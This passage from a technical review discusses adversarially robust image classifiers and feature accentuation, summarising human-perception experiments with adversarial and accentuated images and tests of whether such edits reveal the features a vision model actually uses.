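Gaziv's group ranked the networks by the smallest edit that made people choose the target more than 10% of the time. The network trained with a budget of 3 came first, and the one trained with a budget of 10 was close behind. The network trained with a budget of 1 did worse than blending photographs, and the standard network never reached the threshold. Srinivas and colleagues had found that gradient alignment kept rising with robustness on full-size ImageNet. But the human results suggest that the benefit levels off or reverses somewhere above a budget of 3, although three robust networks are too few to locate the peak.

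The results depended only modestly on the seed image. At a norm of 30, people chose the target in 60% of cases for ordinary test photographs, 51% for pictures of the same categories from other sources, and 55% for arbitrary photographs from the internet and social media. With pure noise as the seed, the figure was 70%, perhaps because no original object competed with the new one. The disruption results hardly changed when the viewing time varied between 100 and 800 milliseconds, so they don't depend on showing images too briefly for normal recognition.

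Edits had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as much as they disrupted a network. To make the comparison fair, Gaziv and colleagues tested a second network with the same design and training as the one used to optimize the edits but a different random start, because nobody can optimize a picture directly against a human brain. People may have responded to the same features with a higher threshold, or the network may also have responded to parts of the edit that people ignored.

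### Comparing networks without using gradients

Gaziv and colleagues edited images by following each network's gradient, so their results don't show whether standard and robust networks also differ in which pictures they score highly when the search doesn't use gradients. Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* with an evolutionary search. A generative network turned lists of 4,096 numbers into pictures. In each round, the search tried 50 lists, measured the classifier's response to the pictures, and used the best lists to choose the next 50.

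The researchers made two kinds of picture for units that give class scores, such as the "cup" unit. A *preferred image* makes the unit as active as possible. An *invariant image* keeps the unit about as active as a reference photograph does, but differs from that photograph as much as possible. They measured the difference either in the pixels or in the activity of a middle or late layer.

Twenty-five people saw 540 pictures for 50 milliseconds each, followed by a mask of random noise, and chose among 12 categories. They recognised the robust ResNet-50's preferred images about as accurately as natural photographs, and did much worse on the standard network's. The robust network's advantage was 33 times its standard error for the preferred images and 37 times for the invariant images. The differences are therefore very unlikely to be chance, but these ratios don't measure how large they are.

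Tausani's group also gave the task to other classifiers. The accuracy of the robust ones correlated strongly with that of people across the kinds of picture, so their scores give a rough idea of the sizes involved:

| Where the invariant image differs most from the photograph | Standard network's images, accuracy of six robust classifiers | Robust network's images, accuracy of six robust classifiers |
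|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 22.4% | 93.6% |
| Middle layer | 25.6% | 85.7% |
| Late layer | 63.6% | 88.8% |

The gap between the standard and robust networks also narrowed at deeper layers for human viewers. They recognised the standard network's images most easily when the difference was in a late layer, and the robust network's images most easily when the difference was in the pixels. Adversarial training therefore doesn't make everything a unit tolerates equally recognisable.

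The generative network, a strong image prior, removed the fine-grained patterns that preferred images from standard networks usually contain. But the pictures for both classifiers came from the same generator and search, so the prior can't be the reason people recognised one set better. A standard classifier gives high scores to many pictures that people can't name, even when the pictures look natural.

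The searches for invariant images started from random lists of numbers, not from the reference photographs, so the results are evidence about what the classifiers respond to but don't directly test edits that start from a real image. They do show why a single accentuation can mislead, because very different pictures can activate the same unit about equally and people may recognise only some of them.

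### Enhancing a photograph's own category

In *L-WISE*, Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) used a robust ResNet-50 to raise the score of the category each photograph already showed, which is close to accentuation. They showed the resulting images for 17 milliseconds each to 62 people, who chose from 16 kinds of animal.

People correctly named 75% of the unaltered photographs and 84% of the photographs after edits with a norm of up to 20, or about 13 grey levels per value. The gains were larger for difficult photographs. Three conventional methods of improving contrast and lighting had no significant effect, although they changed the pictures more, by average norms of 26 to 106. General sharpening or brightening is therefore unlikely to explain the benefit.

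The same network's scores also predicted which pictures people found hard. When one correct and one wrong response were chosen at random from those to pictures that no network had edited, the network's score for the correct category was higher on the correctly answered picture 72% of the time. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on optimized images, but a large, centred, well-lit animal could be easy for both people and the network even if they recognised it by different features.

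Talbot and colleagues then tested whether edited pictures could teach people unfamiliar categories. Participants learned to tell apart four species of moth or four kinds of skin lesion, with feedback after each of 128 training pictures. The first 16 pictures had edits with a norm of up to 8. The limit then halved with each block of 16, and the last two blocks contained no edits. In the final test, participants classified 40 new, unaltered pictures without feedback.

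For some groups, the researchers also used the network's scores to select easier pictures for the early part of training. The table shows accuracy on the final test, where guessing would give 25%.

| Training pictures | Moths | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Random and unaltered | 47% | 38% |
| Edited, strongest edits first | 58% | 45% |
| Edited, in shuffled order | 53% | 39% |
| Easier and unaltered, easiest first | 49% | 44% |
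| Easier and unaltered, in shuffled order | 58% | 45% |
| Easier and edited, easiest and strongest first | 60% | 47% |

The paper's headline gains of 33% to 72% are increases in the margin above chance. For skin lesions, the combined method raised that margin from about 13 percentage points to 22. The smallest gain came from a third task, in which people distinguished two kinds of tissue in colon images. Training with the combined method also took 20% to 23% less time.

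Because the final pictures were unaltered, the learners must have learned something that also works on natural images. They saw real photographs with correct labels, so they didn't depend on the edits alone, unlike the networks that Ilyas and colleagues trained on wrongly labelled pictures. The edits could have helped by drawing attention to features that were already visible, for example by enlarging the spots on a moth's wings.

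The edits may also have helped by removing distractions. In one photograph of an antelope, the optimization blurred or nearly erased the buffalo behind it. Easy, unaltered pictures gave about the same benefit as edited ones, which fits the idea that both show the category more clearly. Adding edits to the easy pictures didn't significantly improve accuracy over edits alone.

Clearer pictures can be less representative. With large budgets, the edits made different harmless moles all look like smooth, uniform blobs. This exaggerates a real difference from melanomas, which tend to have irregular borders, but hides how much harmless moles vary. A doctor who used such an edit to explain one patient's picture would see what the network associates with harmless moles in general, and could overlook the details of that mole.

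### Small effects of standard perturbations

Perturbations made with standard networks can also influence people, but much more weakly. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, optimized perturbations against ten standard networks at once. A layer added in front of the networks blurred the picture more the further it was from the centre, roughly as the eye does. Each pixel value could change by up to 32 grey levels, so the perturbations were visible, but viewers with unlimited time could generally still recognise the original object.

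The 38 participants saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of masks, and chose between two categories. In one condition, neither category was correct. For example, a participant might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between "dog" and "cat". For all three pairs of categories, people chose the perturbation's target significantly more than half the time, which a general loss of image quality could not cause.

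When the correct answer was available, the perturbations also caused more errors than the same perturbations flipped upside down. Flipping keeps the amount and texture of the noise but breaks its alignment with the photograph, and the flipped versions almost never fooled other networks. Across the three pairs of categories, participants were less accurate with the original perturbation than with the flipped one in 61 of 91 cases.

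A later study suggests that some of these errors may have occurred simply because the perturbations covered parts of the animal that people needed to see. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, repeated the cat-and-dog task without a time limit. People still made more errors with the original perturbations (13.5%) than with the flipped ones (8.9%).

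To avoid this problem, Veerabadran's group used smaller changes, of at most 2 to 16 grey levels per value, and showed people two versions of the same photograph side by side. Viewers could look for as long as they liked before choosing the one that looked more like a given category. Both versions had the same obvious content, so it couldn't determine the choice. Each of three experiments, with nearly 400 participants apiece, used a different comparison:

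| The two versions | Question | Average preference for the version the networks favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Correct category raised, and correct category lowered | Which looks more like the correct category? | 53% to 55% |
| Another category raised, and the same perturbation flipped left to right | Which looks more like that other category? | 55% to 57% |
| One wrong category raised, and a different wrong category raised | Which looks more like one of the two wrong categories? | 55% to 57% |

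The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, averaged over all perturbation sizes. The third comparison is the most informative, because the question switched between the two wrong categories while the pictures stayed the same. If viewers had just preferred the sharper or less distorted picture, their choices wouldn't have followed the question.

Perturbations limited to 2 grey levels still had a reliable effect. In the third comparison, people chose the predicted picture 52% of the time at this limit, while a network that was not used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. If the perturbation determined some of the choices and the rest were coin flips, it determined about 4% of the human choices and 71% of the network's. So a change can slightly influence people's answers even when it is too faint for them to interpret.

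This is compatible with the experiment by Gaziv and colleagues, in which perturbations from a standard network showed no targeted effect. Their participants had nine possible answers and could report the object in the photograph, so a slight bias towards another category would rarely have changed a response. Gaziv and colleagues also took these perturbations from a single network, whereas Veerabadran and colleagues used six and randomly rotated, scaled and shifted the picture during optimization. Both steps tend to make perturbations easier for people to interpret.

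When people compared perturbations from vision transformers with those from convolutional networks, they also preferred the transformers' version a little over 60% of the time. The transformers' perturbations followed edges in the photograph more closely, and people were slightly more likely to choose the version with stronger edges. But when the researchers tested each design separately, the human biases were 52.5% and 51.5%, a difference that was not statistically reliable.

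### Why people's answers don't identify the model's cue

A fixed list of answers can make an edit seem more recognisable than it is. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, reported that people could reliably anticipate how a machine would label many kinds of adversarial image, including patterns like television static. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, disputed this, finding that people's agreement with the machine was weak and varied greatly between people and images. They attributed much of it to educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. When they controlled the choice of images and answers, agreement fell almost to chance.

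Such guesses could have raised the scores in the experiment by Gaziv and colleagues. If an edit added several thin legs but nothing else recognisable, a viewer could rule out everything except "crab" and "insect" and would then guess the target half the time, more than four times the chance rate of 11%. Gaziv and colleagues noted that edits starting from noise often looked unconvincing for some categories, although people chose the target in 70% of cases. Guessing can't explain the whole result, because viewers had the same nine answers for the standard network's edits, which had no targeted effect. The robust network's edits must have contained some visible cue, but people may not have seen a complete animal.

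Even if every viewer recognised the target immediately, their answers would not show what raised the network's score. Suppose an edit turns a dog into a bird by adding a beak and some blue sky, and the "bird" score rises by 10 points. Viewers would probably answer "bird" because of the beak, even if the sky contributed 8 of those points and the beak only 2. The horse classifier that Santurkar and colleagues trained appeared to rely on blue sky, so the sky could plausibly contribute that much in a robust network too.

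The learning experiments also don't show which features the network relies on. A moth's enlarged wing spots may help a student identify the species even if the network relies mostly on the texture of the wing. To tell which matters to the network, researchers would have to change the spots and the texture separately and measure its response to each. Asking people to predict the model's behaviour, as in the user test of *Feature Accentuation*, comes closer to testing this than asking them to name what they see.

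## Tests of whether an accentuation shows what the model uses

When optimization towards "zebra" adds stripes to a photograph of a horse, a viewer may draw any of three conclusions, each of which needs its own test: that the stripes raised the score, that the model relies on stripes in natural images, or that the horse already had something stripe-like about it.

### Whether the visible change raises the score

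The edited picture nearly always scores higher than the seed, but the visible change may not be the reason. Frequency weights and random crops slow the growth of fine noise but don't prevent it, so an accentuation can have clear stripes and still get most of its score from a pattern too faint to notice.

A decomposition check would measure how much the stripes contribute. It splits the total change to the seed $x_0$ into a visible part $v$ and an invisible residue $r$, so that the edited picture is

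$$x^* = x_0 + v + r.$$

The researcher then removes the residue and runs $x_0 + v$ through the model. In an invented example, the seed scores 4 and the accentuation scores 24, but the picture scores only 9 without the residue. The visible change alone accounts for a quarter of the gain:

$$\frac{S(x_0 + v) - S(x_0)}{S(x^*) - S(x_0)} = \frac{9 - 4}{24 - 4} = 0.25$$

The residue alone may not account for the other three quarters, because the two parts can interact. If the seed plus the residue scores 16, the residue adds 12 points on its own and the visible change adds 5 on its own. The remaining 3 points appear only when both are present.

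Separating the visible edit $v$ from the noise is difficult. Blurring the change removes fine noise, but it also removes the texture of fur. Projecting the change with an autoencoder keeps only the patterns that the autoencoder can represent, so the result depends on a second network. Two controls would make the result more trustworthy. The first is to check that viewers cannot tell $x_0 + v$ and $x^*$ apart side by side. If they can, the procedure has removed something visible. The second is to apply the same filter to unedited photographs of zebras, because a standard classifier may also give those a lower score when fine detail disappears.

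Shamir and colleagues made this kind of measurement for ordinary adversarial attacks on standard classifiers and found that the on-manifold part produced at most 8% of the effect. The visible part of an accentuation probably contributes more, because image priors favour visible patterns, but the attack results don't show how much more. The validation tests in *Feature Accentuation* use the whole edited picture, so they don't measure how much each part adds to the gain.

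One test checks whether the edits depend on what the model has learned. It replaces the trained weights with random ones in more and more layers, and repeats the optimization each time. If the picture hardly changed as more layers were randomized, it would be coming mostly from the image priors. The researchers used a photograph of a junco, a small songbird, and the four classes that scored highest for it. With trained weights, the edits moved the bird towards each target species. With some layers randomized, the edits moved towards seemingly random targets, and with more layers randomized, the picture stopped changing.

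The priors therefore don't produce the target species by themselves. The unchanged pictures at the end are less informative, because the penalty weight stayed at 0.1 throughout. Random weights can change the scale of the scores, so the penalty may have outweighed them. Adversarial noise also depends on the trained weights, so it would pass this check.

### Whether the model relies on the feature in natural images

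A feature can raise a unit's activity in an optimized picture but play no part in how the network processes natural ones. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Don't trust your eyes* with networks they had built to produce misleading *feature visualizations*, which are pictures optimized from random noise to make one unit as active as possible.

Their *fooling circuit* gives a unit different behaviour on natural images and on visualizations. Take a network with one unit that responds to feathers, with activity $F$, and another that responds to donuts, with activity $D$. The researchers added a small classifier whose output $E$ is 1 for a natural image and 0 for a picture from a visualization run. With a large constant $k$, the circuit computes

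$$B = \max(0,\; D - kE), \qquad C = \max(0,\; F - k(1 - E)), \qquad A = B + C.$$

If $F = 2$, $D = 6$ and $k = 100$, a natural image gives $B = 0$ and $C = 2$, so unit $A$ responds only to feathers. During visualization, $B = 6$ and $C = 0$. All of the gradient then comes from the donut unit, so the optimizer produces a donut.

Geirhos and colleagues used such circuits throughout the last layer of InceptionV1 to swap the visualizations of its units. A variant of the circuit made the units' visualizations show a hidden pattern, such as the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%, because the added classifier distinguished natural images from visualizations 99.49% of the time.

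They also built a version without the classifier. It adds to each unit's activity a term that is zero on natural images and large only when the unit is very strongly activated, as it usually is in a visualization. In one layer of a ResNet-50, this made the visualizations of all 512 units nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy.

These demonstrations used visualizations that start from noise. An accentuation starts from a photograph, which the added classifier would classify as natural, so the fooling circuit would probably fail at least early in the ascent. The version without a classifier is a more relevant warning, because accentuation can also drive a unit far beyond its natural range. Stopping the ascent at an activation level that real photographs reach would reduce this risk.

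Geirhos and colleagues also proved a general limit on what a user can learn from the most activating image. Let $f$ be a unit whose activity lies between $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$. A user who always guesses the midpoint is never wrong by more than $(f_{\max} - f_{\min})/2$. For neural networks in general, knowing which images produce the minimum and maximum doesn't let the user guarantee a smaller error, because another network can have the same two extreme images and behave differently on the rest. The result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't imply that ordinary networks are misleading. It also doesn't apply directly to an accentuation, which is a high-scoring picture near one seed. But an accentuation has the same limitation, since a high score on one optimized picture doesn't determine the scores of other photographs.

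#### Comparing activity across layers

To look for a similar problem in ordinary networks, Geirhos and colleagues compared the activity that different pictures produce in each layer of an unmodified InceptionV1. If a visualization of "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats. They measured the similarity in activity with a rank correlation, rescaled so that 1 is the typical similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the typical similarity between photographs of different classes.

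Visualizations scored close to 0 through about the first two thirds of the layers, meaning that a visualization of a cat was no more similar to photographs of cats than a photograph of a flower would be. The similarity rose only in the last third. The researchers concluded that feature visualizations don't explain how the network processes natural images.

*Feature Accentuation* applied a version of this test, called *path similarity*, to its own edits. The researchers took 1,751 correctly classified ImageNet photographs from 50 random classes and optimized each towards its correct label at five penalty weights (0, 1, 2, 5 and 10). They then correlated the activity of each accentuation with that of natural photographs of the same class, excluding the photograph it started from.

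With a moderate penalty, the accentuations correlated with natural photographs of the class more strongly than those photographs correlated with one another. The researchers called these accentuations "supernatural". Without a penalty, the activity they produced became more like that of ordinary feature visualizations. A strong penalty kept the activity very natural in the early layers but gave worse results in the later ones.

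This similarity is an advantage over visualizations that start from noise, but the seeds explain much of it. Every seed was already a photograph of the target class, so even an unedited seed would match the natural level of similarity. Exaggerating features typical of the class is enough to produce the excess above that level.

A small calculation shows how. Let each photograph's activity be the sum of a pattern that the whole class shares and a pattern of its own, both with variance 1 and unrelated to each other. Two photographs then have a correlation of 1/2. If an edit doubles the shared pattern in one of them, their correlation becomes

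$$\frac{2 \times 1}{\sqrt{(4 + 1)(1 + 1)}} \approx 0.63.$$

The edited picture is more typical of the class than a real photograph. The calculation does not depend on whether people can see the change that doubled the shared pattern.

An invisible change could also produce high path similarity, at least in the later layers. Engstrom and colleagues made a standard network's last layer before the scores respond to one photograph almost as it did to an unrelated one, usually without changing how the photograph looked. A high correlation therefore can't show that the visible part of an accentuation causes the similarity. It would help to measure path similarity again after removing the invisible residue, and to measure it for ordinary PGD noise that raises the correct label's score by the same amount. If the noise also produced supernatural similarity, path similarity would be no reason to prefer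 the readable edit.

Geirhos and colleagues describe their check as necessary but not sufficient, so it is more useful for rejecting an explanation than for confirming one. The published test on accentuations also covers only edits towards the correct label, but users are more likely to need an explanation when a photograph receives a surprising score for another class.

#### Predicting the model's response to new photographs

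A more direct test is whether an accentuation helps people predict how the model will respond to natural images. *Feature Accentuation* includes such a user test, with 50 randomly chosen units from a middle layer of InceptionV1. For each unit, participants saw two natural images, one that activated the unit strongly and one that didn't activate it at all, and guessed which would activate it more. The researchers chose each pair so that both images were about equally similar, in the network's representation, to a third image that also activated the unit.

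One group saw an accentuation of that third image, another saw the photograph in the dataset that activated the unit most, and a control group got no explanation.

| Explanation | Participants | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 50.3% |
| Most activating photograph | 97 | 55.9% |
| Accentuation | 98 | 58.4% |

Guessing gives 50% accuracy, so neither accentuations nor photographs helped much. Assuming people either knew an answer or guessed, those who saw accentuations knew about 17% of the answers, and those who saw photographs knew about 12%.

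The paper reports a p-value of .021 without specifying the comparison. The context suggests it compares accentuations with photographs, which differed by 2.5 points. But the reported standard errors are about 5 points per group, so the standard error of a difference between two groups is about $\sqrt{5^2 + 5^2}$, or 7.1 points. On those figures, neither the 2.5-point advantage of accentuations over photographs nor their 8.1-point advantage over no explanation is statistically reliable.

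A different analysis could have produced the smaller p-value. If every participant answered all 50 questions, each group gave about 4,900 answers, and chance variation in individual answers would contribute a standard error of only about 0.7 points. The 5 points would then mostly come from differences between units. In that case, accentuations might have a reliable advantage for these 50 units that might not extend to others. The group sizes add up to 293, but the paper gives a total of 298.

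The choice of images also favoured accentuations. From the images that strongly activated the unit, the researchers picked as the third image the one most different from the most activating photograph. The photograph group therefore saw an example unlike the images in the question, while the accentuation group saw an edited version of a similar image. This is a fair test of whether accentuations help in cases the best example doesn't cover, but a poor guide to how they compare with photographs in general, especially since a user could look at several photographs at once.

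#### Turning a visible cue into a prediction

In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) asked whether their edits fooled the network through readable features or through "hidden motifs". To find out, they tested the readable features separately, using natural objects.

They made their edits with the image generator BigGAN. They adjusted its internal activity, rather than changing pixels directly, until it produced a patch that made a ResNet-50 assign photographs to a chosen class. The patch covered one sixteenth of the picture and had to work on many photographs and in many positions. A patch that turned bees into flies contained coloured circles, which suggested that the network would classify a bee next to colourful balls as a fly.

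The researchers then pasted a photograph of a traffic light into a photograph of a bee. The network had given "bee" a probability of 55%, but after the edit it gave "fly" 97%. Neither photograph had been optimized, so adversarial noise can't explain the change. Not every small picture has this effect when pasted in. When the researchers used random photographs of the target class as patches, the target's average probability was only 0.24%.

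They call this evaluation a proof of concept, and its figures come from selected cases. For most of the attacks, they tried up to ten natural pictures as patches. They then showed the 6 photographs, out of 50, in which the target's probability had risen most. The success rate could be much lower on unselected photographs. The attack also tests an unusual combination, a bee with a traffic light, so finding out whether the network uses coloured circles to recognise real flies would require a test on photographs of flies.

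The same approach could test the horse classifier that Santurkar and colleagues trained, by putting blue sky behind real zebras and checking whether the "horse" score rises.

### Whether the seed image already contained the feature

Editing an image of an iguana towards "school bus" changed it a great deal, although the model had detected nothing bus-like in it. The misclassified photographs in *Feature Accentuation* are more promising cases, because the wrong class scored highest before any optimization, so something in each photograph must have supported it. In one, the model had labelled a barber shop as a truck, and the accentuation suggested that it had treated a wrinkled curtain as the side of a truck. In another, it had labelled an archery scene as a chainsaw, apparently because orange-tipped arrows resembled the handle and their grey shafts the blade. The curtain explanation is still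 a hypothesis, but smoothing the wrinkles in the unedited photograph would test it. If the explanation is right, the "truck" score should fall.

#### Gradients in places where the feature is absent

Input gradients can highlight parts of a picture that have no influence on the model's current answer. To find out when this happens, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, 2021) built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which they knew which part of each picture mattered. Every picture stacks two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label, and the other contains a square patch with diagonal lines, which is unrelated to the label. The digit is at the top in a random half of the pictures and at the bottom in the rest.

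Standard and robust networks both labelled 99.99% of the test pictures correctly. Blanking the uninformative block left nearly all their answers unchanged, so the researchers knew that the networks relied on the digit. Yet only the robust networks' gradients were concentrated on the digit, while the standard networks' gradients were large in both blocks.

Shah and colleagues attribute the difference to *feature leakage*, in which a gradient highlights places where the informative feature appears in other pictures. When they moved the digit to the top of every picture, the standard networks' gradients highlighted only the digit.

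A simple sum has the same problem. Let a picture have ten positions, of which the last five are always empty. One of the first five, chosen at random, contains $+1$ or $-1$, depending on the label, and the other four contain 0. A classifier that adds up the first five positions is always correct:

$$S(x) = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5$$

If the $+1$ is in position 2, that position supplies the entire score. But the gradient is 1 in all five positions, so a step along it also adds the feature to the other four, where the seed had nothing.

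A network with hidden units could avoid this by responding only to the occupied position. Shah and colleagues proved that, for a network with one infinitely wide hidden layer, a solution with the largest possible margin between the classes can still have equally large gradients in every position where the feature might appear. Real networks with 10,000 hidden units behaved the same way after standard training. After adversarial training, the gradients of networks with the same design highlighted only the occupied position.

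Srinivas and colleagues based their pictures with an irrelevant letter "A" on this work. Their standard network was less sensitive to noise on the letter, but it could still have some leakage, because the remaining sensitivity gives the optimization a gradient to follow there.

In a standard classifier, the location of a visible change can show where the feature would raise the score, but it isn't evidence that the feature was already there. In a horse photograph, for example, stripes might appear on the flank because zebras in other photographs have stripes in that part of the picture, whatever the horse's flank looks like.

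#### Tests on real photographs

With real photographs, nobody knows in advance which pixels matter, so Shah and colleagues used retraining. They ranked the pixels of every picture by the size of the gradient, kept the top $k$ percent and blanked the rest. They trained a new network on the result and measured its accuracy. Then they did the same with the bottom $k$ percent. Their measure, DiffROAR, is the difference:

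$$\text{DiffROAR}(k) = \text{accuracy with the top } k\% - \text{accuracy with the bottom } k\%$$

A positive value means that pixels with large gradients are better predictors of the label. A random ranking gives 0 on average.

For standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the value was negative whenever $k$ was below 40%, meaning that new networks learned more from the pixels with the smallest gradients than from those with the largest. The result varied with the dataset and the network design. On SVHN, a standard network without convolutions had positive values, and on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, a similar network's rankings did no better than random ones.

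Robust networks had clearly positive values on all four datasets, and a larger training budget increased them. A robust network's gradient at the original photograph is therefore better evidence of where the relevant features are. This doesn't extend to the end of a long ascent, when the picture may contain stripes that weren't in the original.

DiffROAR measures whether the selected pixels help a new network, but the original network may have used different ones. It also ranks locations without testing how the gradient would change them. The poor results for standard networks are a reason to test where *Feature Accentuation* makes its changes, but they don't prove those locations wrong, because the method doesn't follow the raw pixel gradient.

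#### Masking the edit

The attribution mask in *Feature Accentuation*, the proposed remedy for edits like the school bus, shows a change only where a heatmap finds enough evidence for the target. For class scores, the researchers made the heatmap with Grad-CAM, which combines a layer's activity with the gradient of the score. The user sets the thresholds by choosing two percentiles of the heatmap values from many natural images. With $a$ and $b$ as the values at the two percentiles, a region with value $u$ between them shows the edit with opacity

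$$\frac{u - a}{b - a}.$$

The picture shows only the seed in regions with a value below $a$, and the full edit in regions with a value above $b$. If $a = 2$ and $b = 6$, a region with a value of 3 shows a quarter of the edit.

The mask can only be as accurate as the heatmap. Grad-CAM also uses gradients, although at an internal layer, so it might give a high value to a region where the target feature would matter but is absent. The BlockMNIST experiments would be a suitable test because the correct mask is known for every picture. It should reveal changes to the digit and hide changes to the other block.

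Covering parts of the seed gives evidence that doesn't depend on gradients. If features of an iguana's head raise the "turtle" score, replacing the head with a neutral texture should lower that score more than replacing an equally large piece of background. A blank patch is itself an unusual input, so testing several replacements would be safer than testing one. Replacing the head could even raise the "school bus" score, if the animal's features had been lowering it.

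### Why a robust model's edit doesn't explain a standard model

A robust classifier's edits may not explain a standard classifier of the same design, even though robust classifiers do better than standard ones on BlockMNIST and DiffROAR. Two classifiers can give the same score to every natural photograph and still rely on different features.

Let $s$ be the strength of the visible stripes in a picture and $t$ the strength of a faint texture. In every natural photograph, the texture is one twentieth as strong as the stripes, so $t = s/20$. A robust classifier computes the score $s$, and a standard classifier computes $20t$. Their scores agree on all natural photographs, so comparing their accuracy on those photographs can't separate them. If we optimize a picture for the robust classifier until $s$ has risen by 10, the change follows that classifier's gradient, which doesn't involve $t$. The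 robust score therefore rises by 10 and the standard score stays the same. The stripes fully explain the robust classifier's score, but the standard classifier doesn't use them.

Features in real photographs are less correlated. Allen-Zhu and Li also found similar weights before and after adversarial training, which suggests that real networks share more of what they learn. But the overlap may differ between pairs of models.

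Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, recorded from the inferior temporal cortex (IT) of monkeys, a late stage of the visual system. They predicted each recording site's activity from a combination of a network's features. A standard ResNet-50 and a robust one predicted responses to natural images almost equally well, but the experiment found a large difference between them.

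For each site, the researchers then used feature accentuation to make a graded series of pictures meant to raise or lower its activity by set amounts, and showed them to the same monkey the next day. The robust network's pictures controlled the firing precisely, but the standard network's gave much weaker control. The robust network's accentuations strengthened coherent outlines, such as face-like curves, while the standard network's mainly changed textures, such as patterns resembling fur.

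The standard network's own accentuations suggest that the robust network's face-like curves don't explain the standard network. Predictions on natural images alone might not have revealed this. The weak control shows that an edit can raise a model's prediction without having the predicted effect on the system the model is supposed to describe. The conference abstract gives no effect sizes and doesn't separate the visible changes from any residue, so the evidence on which features mattered is still preliminary.

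A robust network's edit can still suggest a hypothesis about a standard network, which we can test by running the edited picture through the standard network. If its "zebra" score doesn't rise, the added stripes have no detectable effect on that network in that picture. If the score does rise, the standard network responds to something in the edit, and removing the residue would show whether the stripes are responsible.
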